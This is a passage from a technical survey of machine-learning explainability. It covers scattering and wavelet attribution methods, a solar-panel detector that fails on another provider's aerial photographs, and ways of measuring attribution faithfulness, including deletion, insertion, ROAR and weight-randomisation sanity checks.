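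Their first test had three classes of noisy signals. A "cylinder" jumps up to a plateau and later drops, a "bell" rises gradually and then drops, and a "funnel" jumps up and then declines gradually. A logistic regression on 1,078 second-order coefficients, trained on 100 signals per class, classified about 99% of new signals correctly. The signal found for each class was active around the features a person would choose: the final drop for the bell, the initial jump for the funnel, and both for the cylinder.

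In the second test, each class mixed two of three overlapping triangles, and accuracy was 88.9%. For two of the classes, the search found signals with energy near the peaks of the triangles in that class. For the class that mixed the first and third triangles, it instead found a signal with no energy near the second triangle. Energy at the first and third peaks would have been ambiguous, because each of the other classes contains one of those triangles. The classifier had apparently learned to recognise this class by the absence of the second triangle.

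These results are encouraging, but both tests used artificial data for which the right answer was obvious, and the result would be harder to check on real sonar echoes. The two penalties also shape the answer, and the search did not converge without them. The method produces one signal per class, so it is a global explanation and doesn't show why the model classified a particular recording as it did. The search uses only the model's probabilities, so it doesn't use the known meaning of the scattering features, and Saito and Weber note that it should in principle work for a deep network too.

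### Where fixed features work well

Fixed features have an advantage when training data are scarce, because the classifier doesn't have to learn from examples that a shifted or slightly bent digit is still the same digit. Bruna and Mallat combined scattering with standard classifiers, and Oyallon and colleagues built hybrid networks, in which a scattering transform replaces the first layers of a learned network. Their results, from 2012 and 2017, show how the advantage shrinks as the training set grows:

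| Task | Training images | Accuracy with scattering | Accuracy of a fully learned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 300 | 95.3% | 92.8% |
| | 5,000 | 99.0% | 98.5% |
| | 60,000 | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 38.9% | 34.7% |
| | 500 | 54.7% | 46.5% |
| | 50,000 | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| Photographs, 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 1.2 million | 68.7% | 68.9% with 18 layers, 78.3% with 200 |

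On ImageNet, the hybrid had ten learned layers and about as many parameters as the 18-layer network. It showed that the first layers don't have to be learned, but the best learned networks of the time already performed much better. Bruna and Mallat had anticipated this limit, since photographs of one kind of object vary in ways that no shift, rotation or small deformation can produce. They suggested using scattering for the first two layers and learning the rest.

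The method suits textures better, because a texture is defined by its statistics rather than the position of anything in it. Two textures can contain waves of the same strengths and still look different. Bruna and Mallat found that second-order coefficients could separate one such pair, but first-order coefficients could not. On photographs of 61 materials, with 46 training images of each, their error rate was 0.5% with first-order coefficients alone and 0.2% with both orders. A classifier using the strengths of the Fourier waves had an error rate of 1%. Audio is another established use, although it needs more closely spaced scales than images do, typically at least eight per octave.

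Since 2025, research has mostly used scattering for specialised data or as one part of a larger system. *Multi-branch classification of diffuse cluster radio emission* (2026) applies it to faint radio emission from galaxy clusters. Astronomers had already used it to describe the distribution of matter in the universe, often with better results than the learned networks of the time, and to infer physical properties of the gas between stars from fewer than 100 coefficients. The 2026 encoder-decoder keeps the fixed transform and learns to predict the required output directly from its coefficients, because reconstructing the original signal first would take about 200 optimisation steps.

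## What does attribution by scale reveal about a model that fails on new images?

A heatmap over pixels shows which areas of an image a model relied on, but not what it relied on within them. *Space-scale exploration of the poor reliability of deep learning models* (Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues, 2025) describes this limit for a neural network that detects solar panels in overhead photographs. When the network detected a panel that wasn't there, Grad-CAM highlighted a small area that resembled one, such as a shade house or a grooved veranda. The network could have responded to the grooves or to the overall shape, and the heatmap would look much the same in both cases. When the network missed a real panel, the heatmap highlighted no particular area, so it didn't indicate why.

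This ambiguity matters when the images change. For example, a different camera may blur fine texture but leave large shapes intact. A model that relies on texture will then fail, while one that relies on shape may still work.

### Scales instead of pixels

A wavelet transform rewrites an image as a list of coefficients, each measuring detail of one size at one place. One can recover the original image exactly from these coefficients because the wavelet transform, unlike the scattering transform, takes no absolute values and does no final averaging.

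The simplest version uses only averages and differences. For example, the row of four pixels (9, 7, 3, 5) has an average of 6. The left half averages 8, which is 2 above the row's average, and the right half averages 4, which is 2 below, so the coarse coefficient is 2. The first pixel of the left half is 1 above that half's average, and the first pixel of the right half is 1 below its half's average, so the fine coefficients are 1 and −1. The numbers 6, 2, 1 and −1 determine the whole row. The first pixel, for instance, is 6 + 2 + 1 = 9.

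Now compare two models of this row:

A = x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄  and  B = x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄.

Changing any pixel by 1 changes either model's score by 1, so a saliency map that ignores signs is identical for both. But A's score is 4 times the coarse coefficient, and B's is twice the difference between the two fine coefficients. Attribution to coefficients therefore shows that A compares the two halves, while B compares neighbouring pixels. A pixel map with signs would also distinguish the models, but in a photograph with 50,000 pixels nobody can work out the scale from the pattern of signs.

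The transform typically separates a photograph into details of 1–2, 2–4 and 4–8 pixels and a coarse picture of what remains. It also splits the details at each size into horizontal, vertical and diagonal ones.

### WCAM: masking the coefficients

The wavelet scale attribution method (WCAM), which Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision*, applies the idea of random masks to wavelet coefficients:

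1. Compute the wavelet transform of the image and divide it into a grid of 28 × 28 regions.
2. Multiply the coefficients by many different masks, and turn each result back into an image.
3. Run the model on these images.
4. For each region k, estimate how much of the variation in the score involves that region.

The last quantity is the total Sobol index. If A and B are two independent masks, and C is a copy of A that takes its value for region k from B, the index is

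Tₖ = E[ (f(A) − f(C))² ] / (2 · variance of f).

If the masks in the running example switch each feature on or off with equal probability, the indices are 0.41 for x₁ and 0.70 for x₂. They sum to more than 1 because both include the interaction. They can't be negative, so WCAM shows that a region matters but not whether it raises or lowers the score.

In one of the original examples, a classifier recognised a fox by its ear and hind leg. A pixel map would show only these two places. WCAM showed that the ear mattered at 1–2 pixels, the scale of its fur, and at 2–4 pixels, the scale of its outline. The leg mattered only at 4–8 pixels, the scale of its overall shape.

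The method is slow because it needs N·(K + 2) model runs for K regions and N pairs of masks. With 784 regions, even ten pairs require 7,860 runs. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) describes a method for very large images that saves runs by subdividing only the regions whose removal changes the score. This method needed a median of 176 runs on microscope slides with more than a billion pixels. It uses wavelets only to fill in the removed regions and to rank the regions it did not subdivide, so its result is again a map of which places matter, not which scales.

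### WAM: gradients for the coefficients

The wavelet attribution method (WAM) uses gradients instead of masks. In *One Wave To Explain Them All*, Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025) treat the model as a function of the wavelet coefficients z by first converting them back into the input W⁻¹(z). One backward pass then gives the slope of the score with respect to every coefficient. The same procedure works for sounds, images and three-dimensional scans.

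One version of WAM averages the slopes over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does. The other applies integrated gradients to the coefficients instead of the pixels. Its attributions are complete, so adding them up by scale gives each scale's share of the score. Kasmi and colleagues prove this only for smooth wavelets, but the restriction is unnecessary for digital images, because W⁻¹ computes each pixel as a weighted sum of coefficients. For the same reason, a straight line between two lists of coefficients is also a straight line between the two images. This version of WAM therefore uses the same average slopes as ordinary integrated gradients, and its contribution is to regroup them by scale.

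The table below compares the better version of WAM in each test with the best other method. "Faithfulness" here measures how fast the predicted probability rises when one adds the most important parts first, minus how slowly it falls when one removes them first.

| Test | WAM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, faithfulness (average of four networks) | 0.386 | 0.107 (Grad-CAM) |
| Photographs, correlation between attributions and drops in probability | 0.213 | 0.228 (integrated gradients) |
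| Short sound recordings, faithfulness | 0.197 | 0.264 (integrated gradients) |
| Scans of adrenal glands, faithfulness, transformer | 0.106 | −0.004 (guided backpropagation) |
| Scans of adrenal glands, faithfulness, convolutional network | −0.224 | 0.115 (SmoothGrad) |
| Photographs, most important point lies on the object (average of four networks) | 61% | 47% (Grad-CAM) |

WAM's large lead in the first row may partly reflect the unit of measurement. The test adds and removes wavelet coefficients for WAM, and a few coarse coefficients already produce a blurred version of the whole picture, while a few pixels on a black background show almost nothing. WAM was also clearly better in the last row, which is easier to interpret because it only measures whether the method points to the right place.

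Kasmi and colleagues also added up the attributions at each scale for 1,000 photographs. An ordinary network relied more on fine detail than three networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations did. WCAM had given the same result, and both agree with earlier experiments that filtered detail out of the images. But the distribution of attribution across scales depends partly on the network's design, since even networks with random weights give more attribution to coarse scales. Comparing similar networks is therefore more informative than examining one network alone.

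In a further experiment, they searched for a mask that removed as many coefficients as possible without lowering the score. They could often remove up to 90% of them. The background disappeared first, then the colours and finally the object's shape, which suggests that the network relied mainly on texture.

### A detector that fails on another provider's photographs

Grid operators need to know how much solar power rooftops can produce, but many countries have no complete register of the panels. A neural network can search aerial photographs for panels, but its accuracy often drops on new photographs. RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, funded the solar panel study and employed two of its four authors.

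The study used a collection of photographs of about 28,000 installations in and near France. For about 7,000 of them, it has pictures from both Google and IGN, the French mapping agency. This makes it possible to change the camera and the processing while keeping the panel and the roof the same, although the dates may differ. Kasmi and colleagues trained a standard convolutional network on Google images reduced to 20 cm per pixel, the resolution of the IGN images, and then tested it on four sets:

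| Test images | What changed | F1 score | Share of panels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 20 cm per pixel | Nothing | 0.98 | 99% |
| Google, outside France | Location | 0.98 | 99% |
| Google, 10 cm per pixel | Resolution | 0.89 | 81% |
| IGN, 20 cm per pixel | Provider | 0.46 | 32% |

The F1 score combines recall, the share of panels found, with precision, the share of detections that are correct:

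F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Changing the image provider reduced the model's performance by far the most, and nearly all of the drop came from missed panels. Location had no measurable effect, but the foreign images came from neighbouring countries, so the study provides little evidence about more distant ones.

### What the scattering model can show

To find out which scales were responsible, Kasmi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on scattering features. It scored 0.57 on Google images and 0.59 on IGN images, compared with 0.47 for random guessing. They interpret this classifier as using clean detail about two pixels wide. Since its score hardly changed between providers, they conclude that such detail transfers well but distinguishes panels poorly. The convolutional network did much better on Google images, so they infer that it also uses coarse features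 above 8 pixels and fine detail specific to Google's images.

This inference is weak. A score of 0.47 for random guessing implies that about 44% of the images contain panels. A classifier that always answered "panel" would then score 0.61 on both sets, which is better than the scattering model. It would also transfer perfectly, without using any features at all. (Some of the other figures for the scattering model are inconsistent. On Google images, for instance, it supposedly found 89% of the panels and missed 48%, so the F1 scores are the safer guide.)

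Even a good scattering model would not show what a different network uses. The scattering model might also have failed because it combined the features linearly or, as Kasmi and colleagues suggest, because the panels are small.

### Did the coarse scales cause the failure?

Kasmi and colleagues also compared the two providers' images directly. For each of 4,321 scenes, they removed all detail below 8 pixels and measured how similar the two coarse pictures were. They then recorded how far the network's predicted probability shifted between the original images. The correlation between similarity and shift was −0.41, so the prediction tended to shift more when the coarse pictures differed more. With a simpler measure, of distance rather than similarity, the correlation was 0.25.

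The correlation of −0.41 is moderate and accounts for about 17% of the variation. The study doesn't report the same correlation for fine detail. Two photographs that differ in their large shapes and shadows probably differ in texture too, so the result doesn't show which difference caused the network to fail. A more direct test would replace the coarse coefficients of an IGN image with those from Google and check whether the network finds the panel again.

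WCAM provided examples of what may have gone wrong. In one Google image, the network relied mainly on the panel's grid pattern, at a scale of 4–8 pixels. This pattern wasn't visible in the IGN image, and the network missed the panel. In another pair, the important coefficients spread from the panel to objects beside it. For a panel that the network recognised in both images, the important scales stayed the same.

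The attributions did not reliably predict the failures, although these examples are plausible. Kasmi and colleagues summarised each WCAM map by the importance of its scales and measured how much this summary changed between providers. That change had a correlation of only 0.18 with the shift in probability (p = 0.19), and a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about one time in five. They nevertheless write that WCAM "consistently captures" the change in the network's behaviour. The p-value suggests a sample of fewer than 100 pairs, so a weak relationship may exist even though this test did not establish one.

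### Training without the fine detail

The analysis led to two changes in training. The first blurs every Google image enough to remove detail not visible in IGN images. The second also sets a random 20% of the wavelet coefficients to zero each time the network processes an image, so the network can't depend on any one scale or place. The table compares them with RandAugment, the study's best existing method of altering training images, and WDGRL, which also learns from IGN images without labels.

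| Training | F1 score on IGN images | Panels found | False alarms on images without panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google images, unaltered | 0.44 | 30% | 4% |
| RandAugment | 0.51 | 37% | 6% |
| Blurring and wavelet perturbation | 0.58 | 47% | 13% |
| WDGRL | 0.66 | 58% | 14% |
| Blurring alone | 0.74 | 98% | 51% |
| IGN images with labels | 0.88 | 96% | 18% |

Kasmi and colleagues prefer the combined method to blurring alone because blurring alone falsely detects panels in half of the images without them. But the F1 scores depend on how common panels are in the test set. If only one image in 50 showed a panel, about 96% of detections would be false with blurring alone, and about 93% with the combined method.

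Both changes also lowered the network's F1 score on Google images, from 0.98 to 0.82 with blurring and to 0.90 with the combined method. RandAugment caused no such drop. The new methods also had a small advantage in the comparison, because the researchers chose the amount of blur by looking at IGN images.

It's unclear how much the combined method improved the network's ability to recognise panels. The method found more panels but also raised more false alarms, which is what happens when a classifier's cut-off for reporting a panel is lowered. Without results for several cut-offs, we can't tell whether lowering the original network's cut-off would have worked as well.

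The results for fine detail are more convincing than those for coarse shapes because the researchers changed the training and observed the effect. Blurring more than tripled the share of panels found, while false alarms rose by a smaller but still large amount. The reverse experiment supports the same conclusion. A network trained on the less detailed IGN images scored 0.91 on Google images, while the original network, trained on Google images, scored 0.46 on IGN images. This suggests that the sharpest available images aren't necessarily the best for training such a detector.

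### Correcting the count instead of the detector

The same group has since found a way to use an imperfect detector. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (Kasmi, Saint-Drenan and colleagues, 2026) measures the detector's errors separately in each French department and corrects the totals. If 90% of the detections in a department are correct and the detector finds 60% of the installations, then 100 detections imply 100 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 150 installations. The group estimated the error rates by checking a sample of detections by hand and by looking up known installations among the detections.

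For small installations (up to 36 kW), the detector found a total capacity of 2.90 gigawatts. The correction raised this to 4.03 gigawatts, with a 99% interval from 3.96 to 4.11, while the grid operator's records showed 3.90. The records were much less complete in some places, and in Corse-du-Sud they covered only 39% of the estimated capacity. The correction required new measurements of the detector's errors but no explanation of its decisions, and the errors would probably have to be measured again for a new set of photographs.

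## How is an explanation's faithfulness measured?

An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model behaves, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A heatmap that highlights the snow is faithful, but a developer who judges heatmaps by eye would prefer a plausible but wrong one that highlights the dog, and would miss the classifier's fault. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) warn in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that false but persuasive explanations can create unsupported confidence in a model.

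One of the tests of WAM checked whether the most important pixels lie on the object. Such tests measure plausibility, and their results can disagree with those of faithfulness tests. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) compares attribution methods on about 1,480 images. One method scored better than another on two measures of overlap with the object but worse on the insertion test, which measures faithfulness.

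Faithfulness is harder to measure because there is usually no answer key. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), anyone who already knew what mattered to the model would not need an attribution. Most tests therefore change the input and check whether the model responds as the explanation implies. Without known answers, according to *XAI-Units* (2025), such tests usually give only a rough idea of how a method compares with others. (Some researchers instead build models with planted answers, and others test stability, which is a separate property.)

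### The main measures

Deletion and insertion, the best-known tests, use only the order in which an attribution ranks the features. Deletion sets the features to their reference values one after another, starting with the most important, and records the score at each step. Insertion starts from the reference input and restores the features in the same order. The average height of each curve summarises it:

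deletion = 1/(d + 1) · Σ f(x without its top k features)

insertion = 1/(d + 1) · Σ f(only the top k features of x),

where k runs from 0 to d. A faithful ranking should make the score fall quickly in deletion and rise quickly in insertion, so low deletion and high insertion are better.

In the running example, with (0, 0) as the reference, removing x₂ first gives scores of 6, 1 and 0, an average of 2.33. Removing x₁ first gives 6, 2 and 0, an average of 2.67. The lower average is better, so the deletion test favors ranking x₂ first, and the insertion test favors the same order. Occlusion (4, 5), Shapley values (2.5, 3.5) and integrated gradients (2, 4) all rank x₂ first, so neither test can distinguish them.

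Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which come from research on text, evaluate a set R of supposedly important features, such as the top k:

comprehensiveness(R) = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency(R) = f(x) − f(only R).

High comprehensiveness means the prediction depends on R. Despite the name, low sufficiency means R is enough to support the prediction on its own. If R contains only x₂ in the running example, comprehensiveness is 6 − 1 = 5 and sufficiency is 6 − 2 = 4.

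Infidelity also uses the sizes of the attributions. It subtracts a random change I from the input and compares the drop that the attributions predict with the drop that occurs:

infidelity = E[ ( Σ φⱼIⱼ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )² ].

Lower is better, and the result depends on which changes the user decides to try.

### How the test can decide the winner

In the running example, removing x₁ alone lowers the score by 4, removing x₂ alone lowers it by 5, and removing both lowers it by 6. The infidelity of the three attributions depends on which of these removals the test includes:

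| Removals tested | Occlusion (4, 5) | Shapley values (2.5, 3.5) | Integrated gradients (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 0 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Both features together | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All three removals, equally often | 3 | 1.5 | 1.67 |

Occlusion has no error in the first row because its attributions are exactly these drops. Shapley values and integrated gradients have no error in the second row because they are complete. In the third row, the lowest possible error is 1, which the attribution (3, 4) achieves. None of the three methods gives this attribution, but LIME did with one kernel width. Finding the attribution with the lowest infidelity is a regression on altered inputs, much like LIME's. An infidelity score therefore partly measures how closely a method's own altered inputs resemble those in the test.

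The same problem affects tests of language models. Value zeroing sets a token's contribution to zero and records how the prediction changes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that value zeroing should in theory set the upper limit on deletion and insertion tests that measure changes in probability, because it already measures the effect of zeroing. The paper instead counts how often the predicted class flips, which may weaken the method's advantage.

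### When criteria rank explanations in opposite orders

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four yes-or-no features that returns 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They evaluated three attributions, using the two highest-ranked features of each as R:

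| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution does best on one measure. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but the model scores only 1 when given just that attribution's top two features, so they are far from sufficient. Features 3 and 4 matter little individually, but removing both lowers the score from 20 to 1. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the model isn't especially strange. Interactions between features are enough to reverse which attribution does better.

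Shanklin and colleagues describe any test of this kind by three choices:

- **Comparisons:** which altered inputs the test runs.
- **Assessment:** what counts as a good response to each one, such as a large drop or a correctly predicted drop.
- **Aggregation:** how the test combines the assessments into one number.

Eight published measures of faithfulness have been rewritten in a common form. Comprehensiveness and deletion, for example, both measure the drop in the model's score when features are removed, but comprehensiveness removes one set of features, while deletion removes a series of increasingly large sets.

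How a curve is summarized as a single score can also affect which method looks better. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) compares its own image masks with occlusion. Occlusion's curves were steeper at first, but the new masks did better on the area under both curves. Someone who cares mainly about the few most important pixels might therefore prefer occlusion, despite its worse area scores.

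Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because their formulas define different quantities, so measuring each one perfectly would not make them agree. In their view, faithfulness requires an explanation to make an accurate claim about the model but doesn't specify which claim. For example, a list of important features could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it. The explanation's intended use has to justify the choice between these claims.

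For example, a developer who plans to remove watermarks from photographs needs comprehensiveness, which measures whether the prediction depends on the watermarks. An auditor who suspects that a postcode is enough to get an application rejected needs sufficiency instead.

This answer works well when an explanation has a definite use, though it may still leave some choices open. When Shanklin and colleagues applied it to notices that explain credit denials, the purpose of the notices narrowed the choice of reference input but did not settle how to treat interactions. The answer is less helpful for comparing general-purpose methods, which have no single use. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. A claim that one method is "more faithful" than another therefore means little unless the test is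 specified.

### The problem of unfamiliar inputs

Like the attribution methods that alter the input, all these measures rely on out-of-distribution inputs, so the score may fall merely because the input is unlike the training data.

Hooker and colleagues showed how large this effect can be. Their image classifier was correct on 76.7% of ordinary photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new classifiers on photographs altered in the same way, which reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs therefore remained, and the original classifier failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

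Measuring faithfulness by removing features without retraining the model can make a bad explanation look good. Hooker and colleagues showed this on an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative. They tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Removing features in this order quickly reduced the original model's accuracy, as if the ranking were good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed the same until all 12 useless features were gone.

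Results also depend on what replaces the removed pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ranked more than 15 attribution methods by deletion on over 2,000 photographs. The ranking changed substantially when they switched between replacements such as black, noise, the average colour and shuffled pixels.

They also proved that, even for a linear model, the best method can depend on how features are removed. If removal means setting a feature to zero, the best methods include gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion. If it means adding random noise, the best are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. The results differ because setting a feature to zero removes its contribution, while the effect of added noise depends only on the feature's slope. This is the same difference between contribution and sensitivity as in the earlier example of the two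 investments.

Rankings by insertion were more stable, but that stability came from a flaw in the measure. Insertion starts with an image that contains only the replacement, and about 80% of its score came from out-of-distribution images, while the deletion score came mostly from images closer to the training data. Picard and colleagues conclude that insertion mainly rewards methods that quickly make the image resemble the training data again.

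A high insertion score may not require the internal features that supported the network's prediction for the intact image. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes heatmaps optimised directly for insertion, whose scores stayed high after the researchers disabled those features. Entirely black images could also produce high confidence.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues turned their retraining experiment into a test called ROAR (remove and retrain):

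1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop means a better ranking.

They applied ROAR to 18 variants of attribution methods on three image collections, training five networks for each setting to average out chance differences. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than ranking pixels at random, and often worse. Averaging over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, did not help. But two variants of SmoothGrad, one that averages the squares of the noisy gradients and one that takes their variance, did far better than random.

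These results are weaker evidence against the basic methods than they seem. ROAR measures how much information about the correct class remains in the altered images, not how the original network used the pixels. If features x₁ and x₂ are always equal, a model retrained without x₁ can get the same information from x₂, so ROAR finds no drop in accuracy even if the original model relied on x₁. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is a different one and that redundant features can prevent a drop in accuracy. They argue that when accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too.

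The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If the pixels removed for "bird" form a bird shape, a retrained network can learn to recognise the outline. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), a test called ROAD revealed this problem and fills in the missing pixels instead of retraining. Removing pixels at random reveals nothing about the class, which may partly explain why some methods did worse than random in ROAR.

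ROAR also seems to favour smooth heatmaps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports an experiment on small photographs in which just smoothing one method's heatmaps raised its ROAR result to the level of the best methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds a persistent bias towards blurriness in both ROAR and ROAD. This is likely because a network can guess a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole missing object. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two successful methods removed whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels. The two methods may therefore have succeeded partly because of the shape of their heatmaps.

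### Filling the gap more realistically

Another approach is to keep the original model and look for a better way to replace the removed part of the image. Picard and colleagues argue that a replacement should remove the information in a region while keeping the image familiar to the network. None of the standard replacements they tested did both well. Those that removed more information also made the images less familiar.

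An image generator can produce realistic replacements, but it may put back what the test was supposed to remove. Picard and colleagues illustrate this with the classifier that recognises huskies by snow. If the test removes the snow, the generator fills the gap with new snow because the rest of the image shows a dog in a winter landscape. If the test removes the dog, the generator fills that area with snow as well, which adds evidence for "husky". The test would then wrongly suggest that the snow hardly matters.

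One proposed replacement image is computed separately for each network. An optimiser searches for an image that makes all the inputs to the network's last layer zero, so that the image contains no evidence for any class. This replacement removed information more efficiently than the standard ones and stayed closer to the training data. However, the optimiser may not find the best such image, and the test still pastes pieces of one image into another.

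The 2026 work on video also generates new content for the removed parts. It compares each result with the effect of deleting the same number of items at random, which helps show whether the effect depends on which items were deleted or only on how many.

### Training models to accept masked inputs

A more direct solution is to train the model on inputs with missing parts, so that a missing part is no longer unfamiliar. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar did this when they adapted the language model RoBERTa to 16 classification datasets. They left half the examples in each batch intact. In the other half, they replaced a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, with a special mask token.

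The new training did not reduce accuracy on ordinary text, but it took about twice as long and was sometimes unstable on two artificial datasets. When every token was masked, the new models did about as well as always guessing the most common class, and a model trained in the usual way did worse. In a statistical test on the models' internal values, partly masked texts were consistently in distribution only after the new training. Such a test can miss a problem, so passing it does not prove that there is none.

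With these models, Madsen and colleagues could measure faithfulness without retraining. They masked the most important tokens, recalculated the attributions, masked more tokens, and so on, and compared the fall in performance with that from random masking. The table shows the area between the two curves for sentiment classification of film reviews, where a negative value means worse than random:

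| Method | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Search for the most damaging masking order | 56.4% |
| Occlusion, one token at a time | 51.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8% |
| Size of the gradient | 12.2% |
| Gradient times input | −3.7% |

The best-scoring methods use the same masking operation as the test, and the search directly optimises the test result, so their lead is unsurprising. Their advantage is easier to defend in this case because masking is now a valid way to test the model. Gradient magnitude is also at a disadvantage because it cannot distinguish tokens that support the prediction from tokens that count against it.

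A model trained on masked text also learns to predict from whatever tokens remain, so its output comes close to the conditional value function from the section on Shapley values. Masking one of two words that always occur together may therefore not change the output, even if the model uses that word.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from adapting a finished model to training one from the start. It defines faithfulness by two conditions. "Agreement" means the attributions predict the effect of a change within a stated tolerance, which is similar to what infidelity measures. "Validity" means training prepared the model for such changes, which addresses the out-of-distribution problem.

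Their model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters and writes text by filling in masked tokens. Because it sees partly masked text throughout training, it learns to treat the mask token as a sign that nothing is known at that position. The model also has a layer of labelled concepts, so it can attribute an output to concepts as well as to tokens. On average, its benchmark results came within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller models covering a thousandfold range of computation, the performance penalty from adding the concept layer did not grow with scale.

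These results show that a model can support masking and remain useful, but they don't establish that its token attributions are faithful. The study's four interpretability measures all concern the concept layer. Exact agreement is guaranteed for concepts, because the model adds up their contributions to produce each score, but not for tokens.

The study's definition of a token's importance also differs from its calculation. It defines importance as the change in the score when the mask token replaces that token, which is occlusion. But Steerling-8B computes integrated gradients, with the mask token as the reference. In the running example, occlusion gave (4, 5) and integrated gradients gave (2, 4), so the two methods aren't interchangeable when tokens interact.

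Integrated gradients also evaluate the model at blends of the mask token's vector and the actual token's vector. The model was trained only on the two ends of this path, the mask and the real token, although Madsen and colleagues describe the path as consisting of states the model was trained on. Since the model accepts masked text, one could test agreement directly by masking each token in turn and comparing the change in the score with the token's attribution. This takes one extra run per token.

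## Do attribution methods pass tests whose answers are known?

Deletion, insertion and similar measures depend on how researchers remove a feature. Some tests avoid this problem because researchers know at least part of the right answer in advance. For example, if they replace a network's learned weights with random numbers, an explanation of the network should change. If they build a model that uses only one feature, an attribution method should identify that feature.

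### Scrambling the network

An edge detector traces the outlines in a picture without using any model. Its output can look like a good heatmap, but it is the same whichever network is being explained. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution methods have the same fault. They replaced the weights of a photograph classifier and several smaller networks with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared each new map with the original.

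Randomizing the model's weights changed the maps from gradients and Grad-CAM. It hardly changed the maps from guided backpropagation, or from the product of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, even when every weight was random.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the attributions. After several blocks of layers had been randomized, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution still resembled the original. With signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods assign zero to black pixels when the reference is black, so even random gradients produce a digit-shaped map for a handwritten digit on a black background.

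In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM gave clearly different maps for it than for a network trained on the true labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive, and integrated gradients still showed its outline. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken the maps from these last two methods for explanations of a working classifier.

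### Objections to the randomisation test

A random network's attribution map may highlight the right object by accident if the image contains only one object. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore designed tasks in which the correct map differs from the one a random network would give. In one task, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the two objects when the network was untrained, but only the espresso when it was trained.

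The evidence consists of example maps compared by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues warned against. Still, the maps are hard to reconcile with the view that guided backpropagation merely recovers the input image, because the baboon would then have stayed visible. This evidence doesn't make the method useful for ordinary photographs, where its maps look much the same for a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods. Sarpong and Commey treat passing it as necessary but not sufficient.

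Another objection concerns how to measure the similarity of two maps. Binder and colleagues found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that similarity can stay deceptively high when the upper layers become random, because some of the input's structure survives. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites this finding and therefore leaves out the structural similarity index (SSIM), a common measure that compares two images patch by patch.

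Cosine similarity can also mislead, because it is high whenever all the numbers are positive and of similar size. The four-pixel maps (3, 4, 5, 4) and (4, 5, 4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.97 but a correlation of 0. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a real case in an image classifier with a built-in heatmap. After full randomisation, the heatmap's cosine similarity to the original was 0.963, although the most important tenth of the patches in the two heatmaps overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

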